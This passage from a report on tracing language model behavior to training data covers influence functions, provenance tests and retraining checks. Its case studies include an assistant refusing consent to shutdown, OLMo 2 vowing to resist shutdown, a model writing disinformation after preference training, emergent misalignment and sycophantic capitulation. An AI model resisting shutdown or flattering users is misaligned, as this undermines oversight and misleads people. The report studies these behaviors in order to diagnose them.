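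An AI-generated entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026), attributes the answers to the chatbots' training data and the way they generate responses. Training is an unlikely explanation for the answers in April, because a developer would have had to collect the posts, train a model on them and release it within a few months. Live search is much more likely, at least for Copilot, which Microsoft built around its Bing search engine. Some of the users asked about bixonimania by name, so a chatbot could have accepted that the disease existed. Others asked only about discolored eyelids and blue light, and a chatbot that replied with the name must have got it from a source other than the question.

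The experiment would have been more informative if the researchers had picked the disease's supposed cause at random from a list that included blue light. If chatbots then named the published cause more often than the others on the list, that would have shown that the posts influenced them. To find out whether the influence came through training, the researchers would also have had to turn search off and wait for models with later training data.

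That wait is a major drawback of planting text. A page probably takes a year or more to go from publication to a released model, and the developer may skip it altogether. Evaluators can at least use the training summaries that EU law requires to find out when a developer stopped collecting data. But the method can't explain the behavior of an existing model or test the effects of text that was online before anyone thought of randomizing it.

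The invented text can also spread beyond the experiment. Bixonimania now has a Wikipedia page and a lot of press coverage, so a newer model may have learned about the disease mainly as a hoax. According to *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*, three researchers in India cited the preprints as real evidence in a medical journal, which later retracted their paper. At least one of the preprints said it was made up, so including a warning in the text isn't enough to protect people.

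A hidden string of random characters does almost no harm, but it reveals little about a model's behavior. Invented facts reveal more but can mislead people, so a made-up dish or board game is a better subject than a disease. Stories about treacherous AI assistants could teach models the behavior the evaluator wants to study, so an evaluator should probably test these stories first on an open model trained for the purpose.

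### Using the order of the training data

Developers also introduce randomness when they shuffle their training data. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the shuffled order to test whether one model derives from another. A palimpsest is a parchment that someone has written over, leaving traces of the older text. A finished model similarly carries faint traces of the order in which it saw its data, because models remember text from late in training slightly better than text from early on.

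Suppose a company sells a chatbot that an evaluator suspects is a fine-tuned version of Pythia, an open model whose training order is public. The test works like this:

1. Sample passages from Pythia's training data and note when Pythia saw each one.
2. Measure the probability that the chatbot gives to each passage.
3. Divide this by the probability from an unrelated model, because some passages are easy for any model to predict.
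4. Calculate the rank correlation between these ratios and the passages' places in the training order.

The rank correlation runs from −1 to 1 and should be close to 0 if the chatbot has no connection to Pythia's training run. To find out whether a positive value could be luck, the evaluator can shuffle the order again many times and recalculate the correlation:

**p = (1 + number of new orders with a correlation at least as high) ÷ (1 + number of new orders tried)**

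If the chatbot is unrelated to Pythia, the real order is another random order, and it is no more likely than the rest to have the highest correlation. As with the nine-digit numbers, this holds whatever the training data contains. Reaching a p-value of 10⁻⁸ this way would take about 100 million new orders, so Kuditipudi and colleagues instead use a standard formula for the distribution of the correlation.

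The correlations are small, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but a large sample makes them detectable. A correlation of 0.01 is about one standard deviation from zero with 10,000 passages and about ten with a million.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, the open model family that includes Olmo 3. They report p-values of at most 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases, although their detailed results list seven exceptions. Three of the exceptions had p-values above 0.01. All three were small models that had become much worse at predicting text, so fine-tuning had apparently erased much of what they had memorized. Models with no connection to Pythia's training run had p-values above 0.1.

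The test also exposed an error in the documentation of Pythia, a widely used model. One version was documented as trained on a deduplicated corpus, but its probabilities matched the training order of the original corpus instead (p ≈ 10⁻⁶⁰).

The method can work with black-box access. When the researchers estimated the probabilities by sampling one next token for each of 3 million passages, they still got a p-value of 0.00016 for an OLMo model. They estimated that a typical test would cost about $179 at May 2025 prices for GPT-4.1 mini.

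If an evaluator finds that a commercial model derives from Pythia or OLMo, the open model's whole public corpus becomes part of the commercial model's known training data. The company's own additions remain hidden, and they may cause the behavior in question. A low p also shows only that the two models are connected in some way. The most obvious explanation is that the company fine-tuned the open model, but it might instead have trained its own model on text that the open model generated.

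The test requires the order of a model's training data, which few developers release, so for most other open models, outsiders can't use it to check whether a product derives from them. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could publish the order of just part of its data, such as the Wikipedia articles, so that others can run the test.

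## Calculating which training documents influenced an output

An evaluator who has both a model's weights and its training data can calculate how much each document contributed to an answer, without planting anything in advance. Researchers call this training data attribution. Most methods build on the influence function, a tool from 1970s statistics. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied it to neural networks, where it estimates how an answer would change if the training data changed, without training a second model.

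### Deriving the influence function

Suppose a model has a single parameter, w, and training has found the value of w with the lowest average loss, J(w), over N examples. Now give one example, m, a little extra weight, ε. Training would then minimize J(w) + ε × L(w), where L is the loss on example m, and the best value of w would move slightly. Four steps give the rate at which it moves:

1. At the lowest point the slope is zero, so J′(w) + ε × L′(w) = 0.
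2. The best w depends on ε. Differentiating with respect to ε gives J″(w) × dw/dε + L′(w) + ε × L″(w) × dw/dε = 0.
3. Setting ε to 0 removes the last term, which leaves dw/dε = −L′(w) ÷ J″(w).
4. If f(w) is the output the evaluator measures, the chain rule gives df/dε = −f′(w) × L′(w) ÷ J″(w).

The second derivative, J″, is the curvature of the loss. It measures how firmly the data as a whole hold the parameter in place. In a model with billions of parameters, each slope becomes a gradient (a list of slopes, one per parameter), and the curvature becomes the Hessian, a table with an entry for every pair of parameters. Dividing by the curvature becomes multiplying by the inverse of that table:

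**influence of m on f = −(gradient of f) × (inverse Hessian) × (gradient of the loss on m)**

Each example starts with a weight of 1/N, so removing one changes f by about −influence ÷ N.

The formula works only if f changes smoothly with the parameters, a condition that *Concept Influence* (2026) states, so an evaluator can't directly use a yes-or-no verdict on whether the model blackmailed someone. f is usually the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to one specific answer, so the result explains that wording and may not explain the general behavior behind it.

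### A worked example with three data points

Suppose a model predicts y = w × x, uses half the squared error as its loss, and is trained on three points: A (x = 1, y = 3), B (x = 2, y = 2) and C (x = 3, y = 7). The best fit is w = 2. The measured output is the model's prediction at x = 10, which is 20.

For point C, the model predicts 6 and the true value is 7, so the gradient of the loss is −3 × (7 − 6) = −3. The curvature is the average of x², or 14/3. The gradient of the output is 10. The influence is therefore −10 × (−3) ÷ (14/3) = 6.43, and the estimated effect of removing C is −6.43 ÷ 3 = −2.14. Refitting the model without C gives w = 1.4 and a prediction of 14, so the actual effect is −6.

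| Point removed | Estimated effect | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.71 | −0.77 |
| B | +2.86 | +4.00 |
| C | −2.14 | −6.00 |

The estimate is close for A and much too small for C. As a result, B is wrongly estimated to be the most influential point, when removing C actually has the largest effect. The formula assumes that removing a point leaves the curvature unchanged, but C contributes 9 of the 14 units of x² that determine the curvature. Removing C makes the curvature much smaller, so w moves further than estimated.

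One document among billions is more like A, so this error should be tiny for a single page, but it can be large for all the pages on a theme. Removing A and C together lowers the prediction by 10, while their separate estimates add up to a drop of only 2.86. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, warn that the estimate can be inaccurate for groups of documents and add a correction term. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, note that the effects of removing a document, changing its weight and replacing part of the training mixture are separate questions, so an estimate for one doesn't answer the others.

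### What breaks in a large model

The first obstacle is the size of the Hessian, which for a model with 52 billion parameters would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, far too many to store, let alone invert.

The Hessian may also have no inverse. For example, if a model predicts y = (a + b) × x, raising a and lowering b by the same amount doesn't change its predictions, so the curvature in that direction is zero and the formula divides by zero. Large networks have many such directions. The standard fix, damping, adds a small constant to the curvature in every direction.

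Step 1 of the derivation also fails, because developers stop training before the loss reaches its lowest point. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) therefore interpret the formula differently. They argue that it approximates what would happen if someone adjusted the finished model to fit the document slightly better, with a penalty for changing its other predictions or moving its parameters far. This is a narrower question than how the model would have turned out without the document in its training data. Grosse and colleagues expect the method to miss large reorganizations inside a model during training.

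Grosse and colleagues applied the formula only to pretrained models, although many of the answers they studied came from a fine-tuned assistant. Their results concern which pretraining text made an answer available to the model, and they can't explain why the assistant gave that answer instead of another.

Some researchers doubt that the repairs are enough. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings they tested. They attribute this partly to errors in approximating the inverse Hessian and to fine-tuning that may not have converged. They also point to a more fundamental problem: changes in a model's parameters don't reliably correspond to changes in its behavior.

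### Cheaper approximations

Kronecker-factored methods approximate the Hessian one layer at a time, replacing each layer's part with two much smaller tables. One table describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other describes how the gradients at its outputs vary together. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, which has 4 million parameters, the two tables have 17 million entries in total, compared with 16 trillion in the layer's part of the Hessian. EK-FAC, the version Grosse and colleagues used, then corrects the estimated curvature along each main direction. An evaluator fits the tables once per model and can reuse them for any question.

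Calculating a gradient for every candidate document in a whole corpus would take about as much compute as pretraining. Grosse and colleagues either searched only the 10,000 passages that shared the most distinctive words with the question, or scanned a large unfiltered sample and used each gradient for dozens of questions. Filtering by words takes less compute, but it misses documents that are related in meaning and use different words.

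Another approach avoids the Hessian by using checkpoints, the copies of a model that a developer saves during training. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) describes the best-known version, TracIn:

**TracIn score = sum over checkpoints of (gradient of the loss on the test text) · (gradient of the loss on the training document)**

The dot product multiplies the gradients for the training document and the test text parameter by parameter, then adds up the results to give a score. A high score means that training on the document would also have improved the model's predictions of the test text. Evaluators can use this method before training finishes, but they need the checkpoints and must calculate new gradients for each one.

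Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, use checkpoints without choosing any test text. They score a training example by how far it moved the model toward its final parameters:

**contribution = (squared distance to the final parameters before the update) − (squared distance after it)**

Measured by distance between parameters, literature contributed relatively more to Pythia models early in pretraining, and science and computing contributed more later. A calculation that uses only the finished model could therefore underrate text that mattered early. But this shift over time didn't consistently appear when researchers scored the same examples by their effect on predicting particular kinds of text. Which documents count as influential depends on what the evaluator measures, and distance between parameters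 isn't a direct measure of behavior.

Random projection reduces storage by multiplying each gradient by a fixed table of random numbers. This compresses billions of entries into tens of thousands while roughly preserving how similar any two gradients are. The evaluator can store one compressed gradient per document and reuse it for every later question. TRAK and LoGra both use this method. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) introduces TrackStar, which also uses it, to search a full pretraining corpus.

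Bayesian influence functions replace the inverse Hessian with sampling. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, nudge the finished model's parameters at random thousands of times, keeping them close to their trained values. Each time, they record the loss on the training document and on the test text:

**Bayesian influence = −(covariance of the two losses)**

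If small parameter changes that make the model worse at the document also tend to make it worse at the test text, the model probably uses the same parameters for both. For simple models with a proper minimum, the main term of this quantity is the classical formula. On the largest Pythia models tested for speed, the method was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC for a small set of texts. It was about as accurate as EK-FAC on an image task but less accurate on a small language model.

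| Method | Main cost | Scale reached |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | One curvature fit, then a gradient per document | 52 billion parameters, at least 10 million passages |
| Gradients along checkpoints | A gradient per document at every checkpoint | 12 billion parameters, 154 checkpoints, samples of 1,000 examples between checkpoints |
| Random projection | A gradient per document, plus storage | 8 billion parameters, 365 million passages, 87 terabytes |
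| Bayesian influence | Repeated passes over every document | Pythia models, 400 passages, 2,000 random nudges |

### Hal and the shutdown question

The 2023 study by Grosse and colleagues, mostly from Anthropic, was the first to apply influence functions to language models of this size. In one of their prompts, they told an AI assistant that an experiment was over and asked whether it consented to being shut down. The assistant refused, saying that it enjoyed living and learning. The researchers then looked for training passages that made this answer more likely in four pretrained models.

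For the smallest model, with 810 million parameters, the top passages shared phrases with the answer but had little to do with its meaning. One described how Anglican churches in colonial America had grown used to "existing under their own authority". Another argued that an Israeli government without a majority had "no right to continue existing".

For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage was a scene from Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2010: Odyssey Two*, in which the ship's computer, Hal, counts down to an engine firing and regrets that the crew can't stay. The second was about a man near death in a desert, facing a snake. Another, from the word-filtered search, was a comic dialogue between the body parts of someone with chronic illnesses. The top results for this model were largely science fiction in which an AI behaves like a living thing, often one that wants to survive. When the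 assistant's answer was about making paperclips or becoming superintelligent, nearly all the top passages were articles about catastrophic risks from AI.

Grosse and colleagues conclude that the model was imitating such text at an abstract level. They found no near-identical sentences in the data, which counts against simple copying. But these lists can make individual passages look more important than they are. An influence of 1 means that adding one more copy of a passage would multiply the probability of the whole answer by about 2.7. For the eight questions they plotted for the largest model, no passage reached 1 and few exceeded 0.1, which corresponds to a rise of about 10%. The answer about shutdown therefore seems to come from a great many passages, and the scene with Hal is only the most prominent one in the sample.

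The published examples also look more relevant than the raw rankings do. Grosse and colleagues usually left out passages whose influence came almost entirely from a few tokens, because these tended to look irrelevant. They say it isn't yet clear whether such passages are errors or real influences. They also searched only a fraction of the corpus and left out some of the model's parameters, including those that relate words to one another.

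A document can state exactly what the model says and still get a low influence score because of its word order. In another experiment, the researchers invented a country called Astrobia and measured how much made-up sentences would help the model complete "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was" with "Zorald Pfaff". Sentences that named the office first had a high influence, but those that began with "Zorald Pfaff" had much less, and what remained came from the name alone.

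Grosse and colleagues checked their approximations against the more limited quantity that the formula calculates, but did not compare them with the results of retraining models without the passages. A separate experiment is needed to test whether removing such text would change a model's misbehavior.

### Text that states a fact and text that changes the answer

Chang and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, ran a much larger search. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on C4, a public collection of web text, and searched all 365 million passages in C4, over 160 billion tokens. They used 5,415 questions about simple facts, such as the country where a college is located. They compared TrackStar with BM25, a standard keyword search that ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight.

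They judged the results in two ways. First, they measured whether the top passages stated the fact, using the mean reciprocal rank, which gives a question 1 point if the first result states the fact, 1/2 if the second is the first to do so, 1/3 if it is the third, and so on. Second, to test whether a retrieved passage changed the model's answer, they trained the finished model for one more step on that passage alone and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

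| Measure | BM25 | TrackStar |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with a supporting passage in the top 10 | 84.5% | 51.5% |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.687 | 0.338 |
| Average rise in the answer's probability | 0.83% | 2.11% |

Keyword search was clearly better than TrackStar at finding text that states a fact, but worse at finding text that changes the prediction. The last row measures the effect of one extra training step at the end, which is close to what TrackStar estimates, so this test favors TrackStar. Chang and colleagues chose it because retraining the model without the passages would have cost too much.

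The passages show why the two searches differ. When the model completed a sentence with the claim that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a different man named Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model had apparently guessed the city from the name. Other results looked like noise, such as a podcast listing returned for the fact that Cadillac began in Detroit. The redundancy problem can also make influence hard to detect for very common facts, because the model may learn them so early and completely that one more copy barely changes it by the end of training.

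Chang and colleagues also found that a method that does well in a small test can fail in a large one. TRAK had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.401 when it chose among about 300 sentences per question, but only 0.001 when it chose among 19.6 million. This happened partly because some passages have large gradients for any question, so they rank at the top of every list. TrackStar largely fixes this problem by scaling every gradient to the same length.

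### Testing the scores against retraining

The usual test of an attribution method is the linear datamodeling score, or LDS:

1. Choose many random subsets of the training data.
2. Train a new model on each subset and measure the output f.
3. For each subset, add up the attribution scores of the examples in it to get a prediction of f.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predictions and the measured outputs, and average it over many test questions.

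A score of 1 means the method puts the retrained models in exactly the right order, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

The LDS measures only whether the predicted outputs are in the right order, as the three-point regression shows. Adding up the influence estimates for each of the three two-point subsets predicts that the model trained on A and C will give the highest output, followed by B and C, then A and B. The actual outputs are 24, 19.2 and 14, in that order, so the LDS is a perfect 1. Yet the same estimates understated the effect of removing C by almost two-thirds and were largest for the wrong point.

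Scores for language models are far from perfect. Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, pretrained models with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters and tested several methods on 500 questions, using 256 subsets for each model size. These are the results for the model with 897 million parameters:

| Method | What it compares | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | Shared keywords | 0.086 |
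| GTE | Similarity of meaning | 0.103 |
| LoGra | Compressed gradients | 0.114 |
| AirRep | Text, using a learned scoring function | 0.144 |
| STRIDE | Changes in the model's internal activity | 0.160 |

STRIDE works somewhat like testing pooled blood samples to find a few infected people. It assigns each document to several overlapping groups and, for each group, learns a small adjustment to the model's internal activity that imitates extra training on that group. It then checks which adjustments make the answer more likely and looks for a short list of documents that would explain the pattern. On the 1.38-billion-parameter model, this took 9.9 hours on one processor and scored 0.167. Dagli and colleagues estimate that LoGra would take 52 hours.

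If the correlation of 0.167 were an ordinary linear one, it would account for less than 3% of the variation between retrained models. Some of that variation comes from the random seed, which no attribution method could predict, so the scores somewhat understate how well the methods work. But LoGra scores only about 0.01 higher than GTE, which doesn't use the model under study. An evaluator who uses gradients to rank pretraining documents may learn little more than they would from a good text search.

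Scores are higher for fine-tuning, where there is less data and each example matters more. On a dataset of safety-related answers, AirRep scored 0.461 and STRIDE 0.400, but that test used only five subsets. On Alpaca, a set of about 52,000 instructions, STRIDE scored 0.243 and LoGra 0.069.

STRIDE also assumes that the effects of documents add up and that only a few documents matter for each answer. The second assumption fits poorly with what Grosse and colleagues found, and it would be wrong for a habit that a model picks up from thousands of pages. When Dagli and colleagues prompted the open model OLMo 2 with "When humans try to shut me down, I will", the model continued with a vow not to be shut down. STRIDE traced this to a legal brief advising contractors on how to prepare for a US government shutdown. The brief may have had some effect, but the match looks a lot like the shared phrases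 that Grosse and colleagues found for their smallest model.

Nishida and colleagues tested their measure differently, by repeating parts of a small model's training, saving every step, and comparing the exact contributions with the estimates from checkpoints. The correlation was 0.62 early in training, 0.81 in the middle and 0.95 late. These results show that checkpoints give a good estimate of each example's contribution as Nishida and colleagues define it. They aren't comparable with STRIDE's much lower figures because they don't test what would happen if the example were missing.

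### Why a black-box tester can't run the calculation

Every version of the influence function needs the gradient of the output, which measures how the output would respond to a small change in each parameter. Nobody can calculate that for a model like Claude by sending prompts and reading the replies. Grey-box access to token probabilities doesn't help either, because they give the value of the output but not its gradient. The title of Koh and Liang's paper is misleading here. It uses "black-box" to mean that a model's reasoning is hard to follow, but their method requires access to gradients and to products involving the Hessian.

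An evaluator who has a model's weights but not its training data can calculate gradients for any text. The result estimates how training on the text would change the model, whether or not the developer ever used it. The sentences about Zorald Pfaff had high influence scores even though Grosse and colleagues had just invented them. A high score for a story about a treacherous computer is therefore not evidence that the story was in the training data.

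The full calculation is possible for models such as Pythia and Olmo 3, whose developers released both the weights and the data, but it would take more computing power and storage than most outsiders have. An evaluator would first have to calculate a gradient for each of Olmo 3's 3.87 billion pretraining documents, and the resulting index would take up about 920 terabytes at TrackStar's level of compression. Searching a sample of the corpus is more realistic, but it may miss the most influential documents.

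Even the developer has trouble tracing an output to reinforcement learning, because the standard formula assumes a fixed set of training examples, which reinforcement learning doesn't have. Dagli and colleagues leave reinforcement learning as an open question for their method. A ranking of pretraining documents could not have led OpenAI to the reward that caused ChatGPT's goblin references, because the ranking would include only documents.

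## Checking attribution of misbehavior by retraining

An attribution score predicts how a model would change if its training data changed, so the way to check it is to change the data and train again. For misbehavior, the check usually has four steps:

1. Rank the training examples by how much they seem to contribute to the behavior.
2. Remove the top-ranked examples and repeat the training.
3. Train another model after removing the same number of examples at random, to allow for the effect of having less data.
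4. Compare how often the two models misbehave.

**effect of the top-ranked examples = (misbehavior rate after random removal) − (misbehavior rate after removing the top-ranked examples)**

An evaluator can also reverse or rewrite examples instead of removing them. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) points out that this may change even an exact ranking of the examples by influence.

Most of these checks concern post-training, which costs far less to repeat than pretraining. To cleanly check the effect of one pretraining passage, *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) compares runs that differ only in that 194-token passage, inserted at step 200 of 9,536. The runs had identical parameters until then and no randomness afterward, so chance can't explain a later difference.

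### A safety failure from preference training

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, studies a failure that nobody deliberately introduced. After supervised fine-tuning, the open model OLMo 2 7B refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. After preference training, it still refused the same request, but complied in 95% of runs when the request included a length limit such as "no more than 50 words".

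To find the responsible data, Goodfire used the model's activations, the lists of numbers that represent a text inside the model:

1. Collect 150 prompts that the model refused before preference training and complied with afterward.
2. For each prompt, subtract the activations for the refusal from those for the harmful answer. The average of these differences is the "probe", a direction that stands for the change in behavior.
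3. For each of the 378,000 preference pairs, subtract the activations for the rejected answer from those for the preferred one.
4. Rank the pairs by how closely this difference points in the direction of the probe.

The top pairs were mostly harmful requests where the preferred answer complied and the rejected one refused. The Allen Institute had chosen the preferred answers by having GPT-4o grade answers from a pool of 20 models. Goodfire then changed the data, repeated the preference training and tested the new models on 120 prompts from real users:

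| Change to the preference data | Relative drop in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the top 30,000 pairs | 63% |
| Reverse the preference in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove every pair with an answer from four of the 20 models | 84% |

The first row is good evidence for a responsibility claim because it comes from the model's own data and training stage. If about 8% of the pairs were left out of training, OLMo 2 would comply with these requests much less often.

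The other two rows are harder to interpret. Reversing a pair removes one training example and adds its opposite, so the 78% includes the effect of 30,000 new examples that favor refusal. Removing four models' answers would discard about 37% of the pairs if all 20 models contributed equally. It's also unclear which models are responsible, since four ranking methods each picked a different set of four. The 84% appears to come from removing the most effective set.

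### Attributing to a concept instead of an answer

Influence functions usually start from one answer, so they tend to find text that shares its wording. *Concept Influence* (February 2026), mostly by researchers at the AI safety organization FAR.AI, gives an example. A fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge by recommending a weapon, and also mentioned identity verification, privacy and speech laws. The standard method traced this answer to training text on themes such as legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences.

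The paper's alternative measures influence on a concept. Researchers can find a direction in the activations that corresponds to "evil", for example by comparing evil answers with ordinary ones. The strength of the concept in a text is then a dot product:

**concept strength = (concept direction) · (activations for the text)**

The influence formula stays the same, except that it uses the gradient of this number instead of the gradient of the answer's probability. For the revenge question, the top themes became historical oppression, conspiracy theories and criminality.

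These themes look more relevant, but that could be because the researchers asked for evil text. They checked the rankings by retraining Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets, each half ordinary examples and half bad ones (extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or wrong math). On all four, removing data by concept changed the model's "evil" score more predictably than removing it by ordinary influence. Training on the full insecure-code dataset gave a score of about 1 out of 100, while training on a small top-ranked part of it gave about 10.

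An evaluator who uses this method has to guess the right concept first. If they suspected that ChatGPT's mentions of goblins came from fantasy novels and chose a "fantasy" direction, they would certainly find fantasy novels, whether or not those novels caused the mentions.

The researchers also ranked the conversations in a real, human-written dataset. Training on all of them raised the evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on the 5% ranked safest gave a score of 0.8, with no loss in the ability to follow instructions. The lower score may come partly from training on less data, since the score generally rose with the amount of data.

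### Some bad advice matters more

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it misbehave more broadly. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice and asked it 44 questions on other subjects. Another model classified about 45% of the answers as misaligned.

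The influence formula can't use the judge's verdicts directly. *Bergson* (2026), the open-source library that they used, gets around this by sampling several answers to each question and weighting them by their scores:

**gradient of the behavior = average of (answer's score − average score for that question) × (gradient of the answer's log probability)**

Paulo and colleagues then removed a fifth of the examples, chosen by different methods, and trained 12 models for each method, varying the starting parameters and the order of the data. For comparison, they ranked the examples with WildGuard, a program that classifies harmful text.

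| Examples removed (20%) | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| Random | About 45% |
| Most influential | About 40% |
| Least influential | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful, according to WildGuard | About 45% |
| Least harmful, according to WildGuard | About 47% |

The influence scores are informative, but the most influential fifth of the data accounts for only 5 of the 45 points. The bad advice is highly redundant, since training on a random 5% of it produced slightly more misalignment than training on all of it. It would therefore be wrong to call the top-ranked examples "the cause" of the misalignment, although the dataset as a whole is a cause.

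Paulo and colleagues couldn't explain why some examples are more influential. These examples tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but selecting examples by those qualities had a smaller effect than selecting them by influence.

Their most important result for outsiders is that the rankings don't transfer well between models. Scores from two training runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for bad car advice and sometimes negative for career and education advice. Removing data also usually had less effect on Olmo 3 when the scores came from another model. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) suggests that rankings may transfer poorly even between versions of one model, because a score describes small changes around one particular set of parameters. An evaluator therefore can't safely assume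 that the documents ranked highest using an open model also matter most in Claude.

### When no examples stand out

Removing the top-ranked data sometimes barely changes a behavior that the training data caused. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model gives up a correct answer after the user objects. For Olmo 3 7B, the rate rose from 12% to 32% during preference training. They ranked the 260,000 preference pairs with Goodfire's method, but removing even the top 60,000 barely lowered the rate.

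The pairs looked harmless. A user corrected a fact in only 11 of them, and none showed a model abandoning a correct answer. The researchers found the cause by changing which models wrote the answers. In about half the data, the preferred answer came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The larger model gives in to users 22.5 times as often. Training on these pairs alone gave a rate of 35%, and reversing every preference gave 0.6%.

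Blank and colleagues trained 15 models, each on answers from a different pair of models. The trained models gave in more often when the preferred answers came from a much more sycophantic model than the rejected ones did. But larger models are often more capable and more sycophantic, so some of this pattern may reflect other differences between large and small models.

The behavior seems to come from a slight difference that runs through the whole dataset. About 75,000 random pairs were enough to produce the full behavior, so there was no small set of bad examples to find by ranking. A failed removal test therefore doesn't rule out the dataset as the cause.

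### Ranking documents from a proxy corpus

All of these checks used the actual fine-tuning or preference data. An outsider who studies pretraining usually has to use a proxy corpus, as Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, did for four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They worked in four stages:

1. Fine-tune each model on subtly harmful advice, and compare its activations with those of a copy fine-tuned on good advice.
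2. Use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into separate "features", to find the features that became stronger.
3. Turn up each promising feature artificially and check whether the model misbehaves.
4. Rank a million web pages from Olmo 3's public data by how strongly they activate the features that passed this test.

Stage 3 gives causal evidence about the model's internal workings. In Gemma 3 27B, turning up one feature that responds to attempts to bring out an "evil" assistant made 62% of the model's answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. The pages that activated such features most strongly included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of abuse and sarcastic political blogs.

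Vetter and colleagues then fine-tuned models on 1,000 examples made from top-ranked pages. In one version, GPT-4o mini tidied up the human-written text. In another, it wrote new conversations based on the pages. As a control, the researchers also used conversations based on random pages. These are the misalignment rates at the same training settings:

| Fine-tuning data | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 2 9B |
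|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked pages, tidied up | 4.6% | 2.3% |
| New conversations based on top-ranked pages | 10.4% | 6.3% |
| New conversations based on random pages | 4.0% | 3.8% |

The tidied pages also made the models much less coherent, with 32% of Gemma 3's answers and 73% of Gemma 2's failing a basic coherence test. The researchers conclude that the content of the top-ranked pages accounts for most of the effect of the new conversations. That fits the results for Gemma 3, but for Gemma 2, random pages produced more than half of the effect.

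The experiment supports only the claim that conversations a model writes from villainous web pages can make a comparable assistant misbehave. It doesn't show that the pages themselves can have this effect. It doesn't rule that out either, because training a finished assistant on 1,000 pages is very different from including millions of similar pages in pretraining.

Nobody outside the developers knows whether the four models trained on these pages, although their data probably contained similar ones. A strong activation shows that a feature responds to a page, but not that the model learned the feature from it. To test whether such pages caused the misbehavior, researchers would have to remove them from the pretraining data and train again, which Vetter and colleagues couldn't afford.

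### How far attribution methods agree

When retraining is too expensive, an evaluator might try several attribution methods and see whether they agree. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compares 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models. The methods rely on gradients, the model's internal states, similarity of meaning as measured by a separate model, or shared words.

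One test measured how well one method's scores predict which of two documents another method ranks higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only between methods that use the same type of information. Between methods that use different types, it exceeded 65% only when one used shared words and the other used similarity of meaning. Rankings based on gradients had almost no correlation with rankings based on meaning.

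One method can accurately predict another's results without being interchangeable with it. Schoenegger and Roth fitted a separate prediction rule for each test text, and such a rule works even if the two methods rank documents in opposite orders. This may partly explain why simple gradient methods predicted the Hessian-based method well even though their overall rankings barely correlated with its rankings.

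Retraining is a better test of whether a cheap method can replace a costly one. Paulo and colleagues found that comparing gradients without the Hessian worked nearly as well as EK-FAC. Goodfire's probe cost about $30 to run on the whole dataset, compared with $320 for a gradient method and $500 for an AI judge. The probe had the largest effect when 30,000 pairs were removed, but the other two methods did better when the fewest were removed.

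The fastest method in *Concept Influence* measures only how strongly each example activates the concept. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, while influence functions took 1,161 seconds. It worked well when the training examples resembled the misbehavior, as with extreme opinions, but sometimes failed completely on wrong math. This is a serious weakness for outside evaluators, who most need attribution when the cause doesn't look like the behavior.

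Some studies skip retraining and test whether a method can find bad examples that the researchers planted. In Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, almost all of a new method's top 100 examples for Llama 2 were planted harmful ones, compared with about 6% of the influence function's. Finding bad examples is useful for cleaning a dataset, but they aren't necessarily the examples that affect the model's behavior most. When Paulo and colleagues mixed good and bad advice, WildGuard told them apart almost perfectly (AUC 0.9998). EK-FAC was worse at this (AUC 0.917), yet its rankings were at least as effective for changing the model's behavior.

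Because the methods disagree, someone could try several and report the one that supports the conclusion they want, as Schoenegger and Roth warn. An evaluator can reduce this risk by choosing the method before seeing any rankings.

### Reinforcement learning

*Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) uses approximate attribution during reinforcement learning to discard some of the answers the model writes for its own training. This can help a developer train a better model even if it doesn't show which answers taught the model a particular habit.

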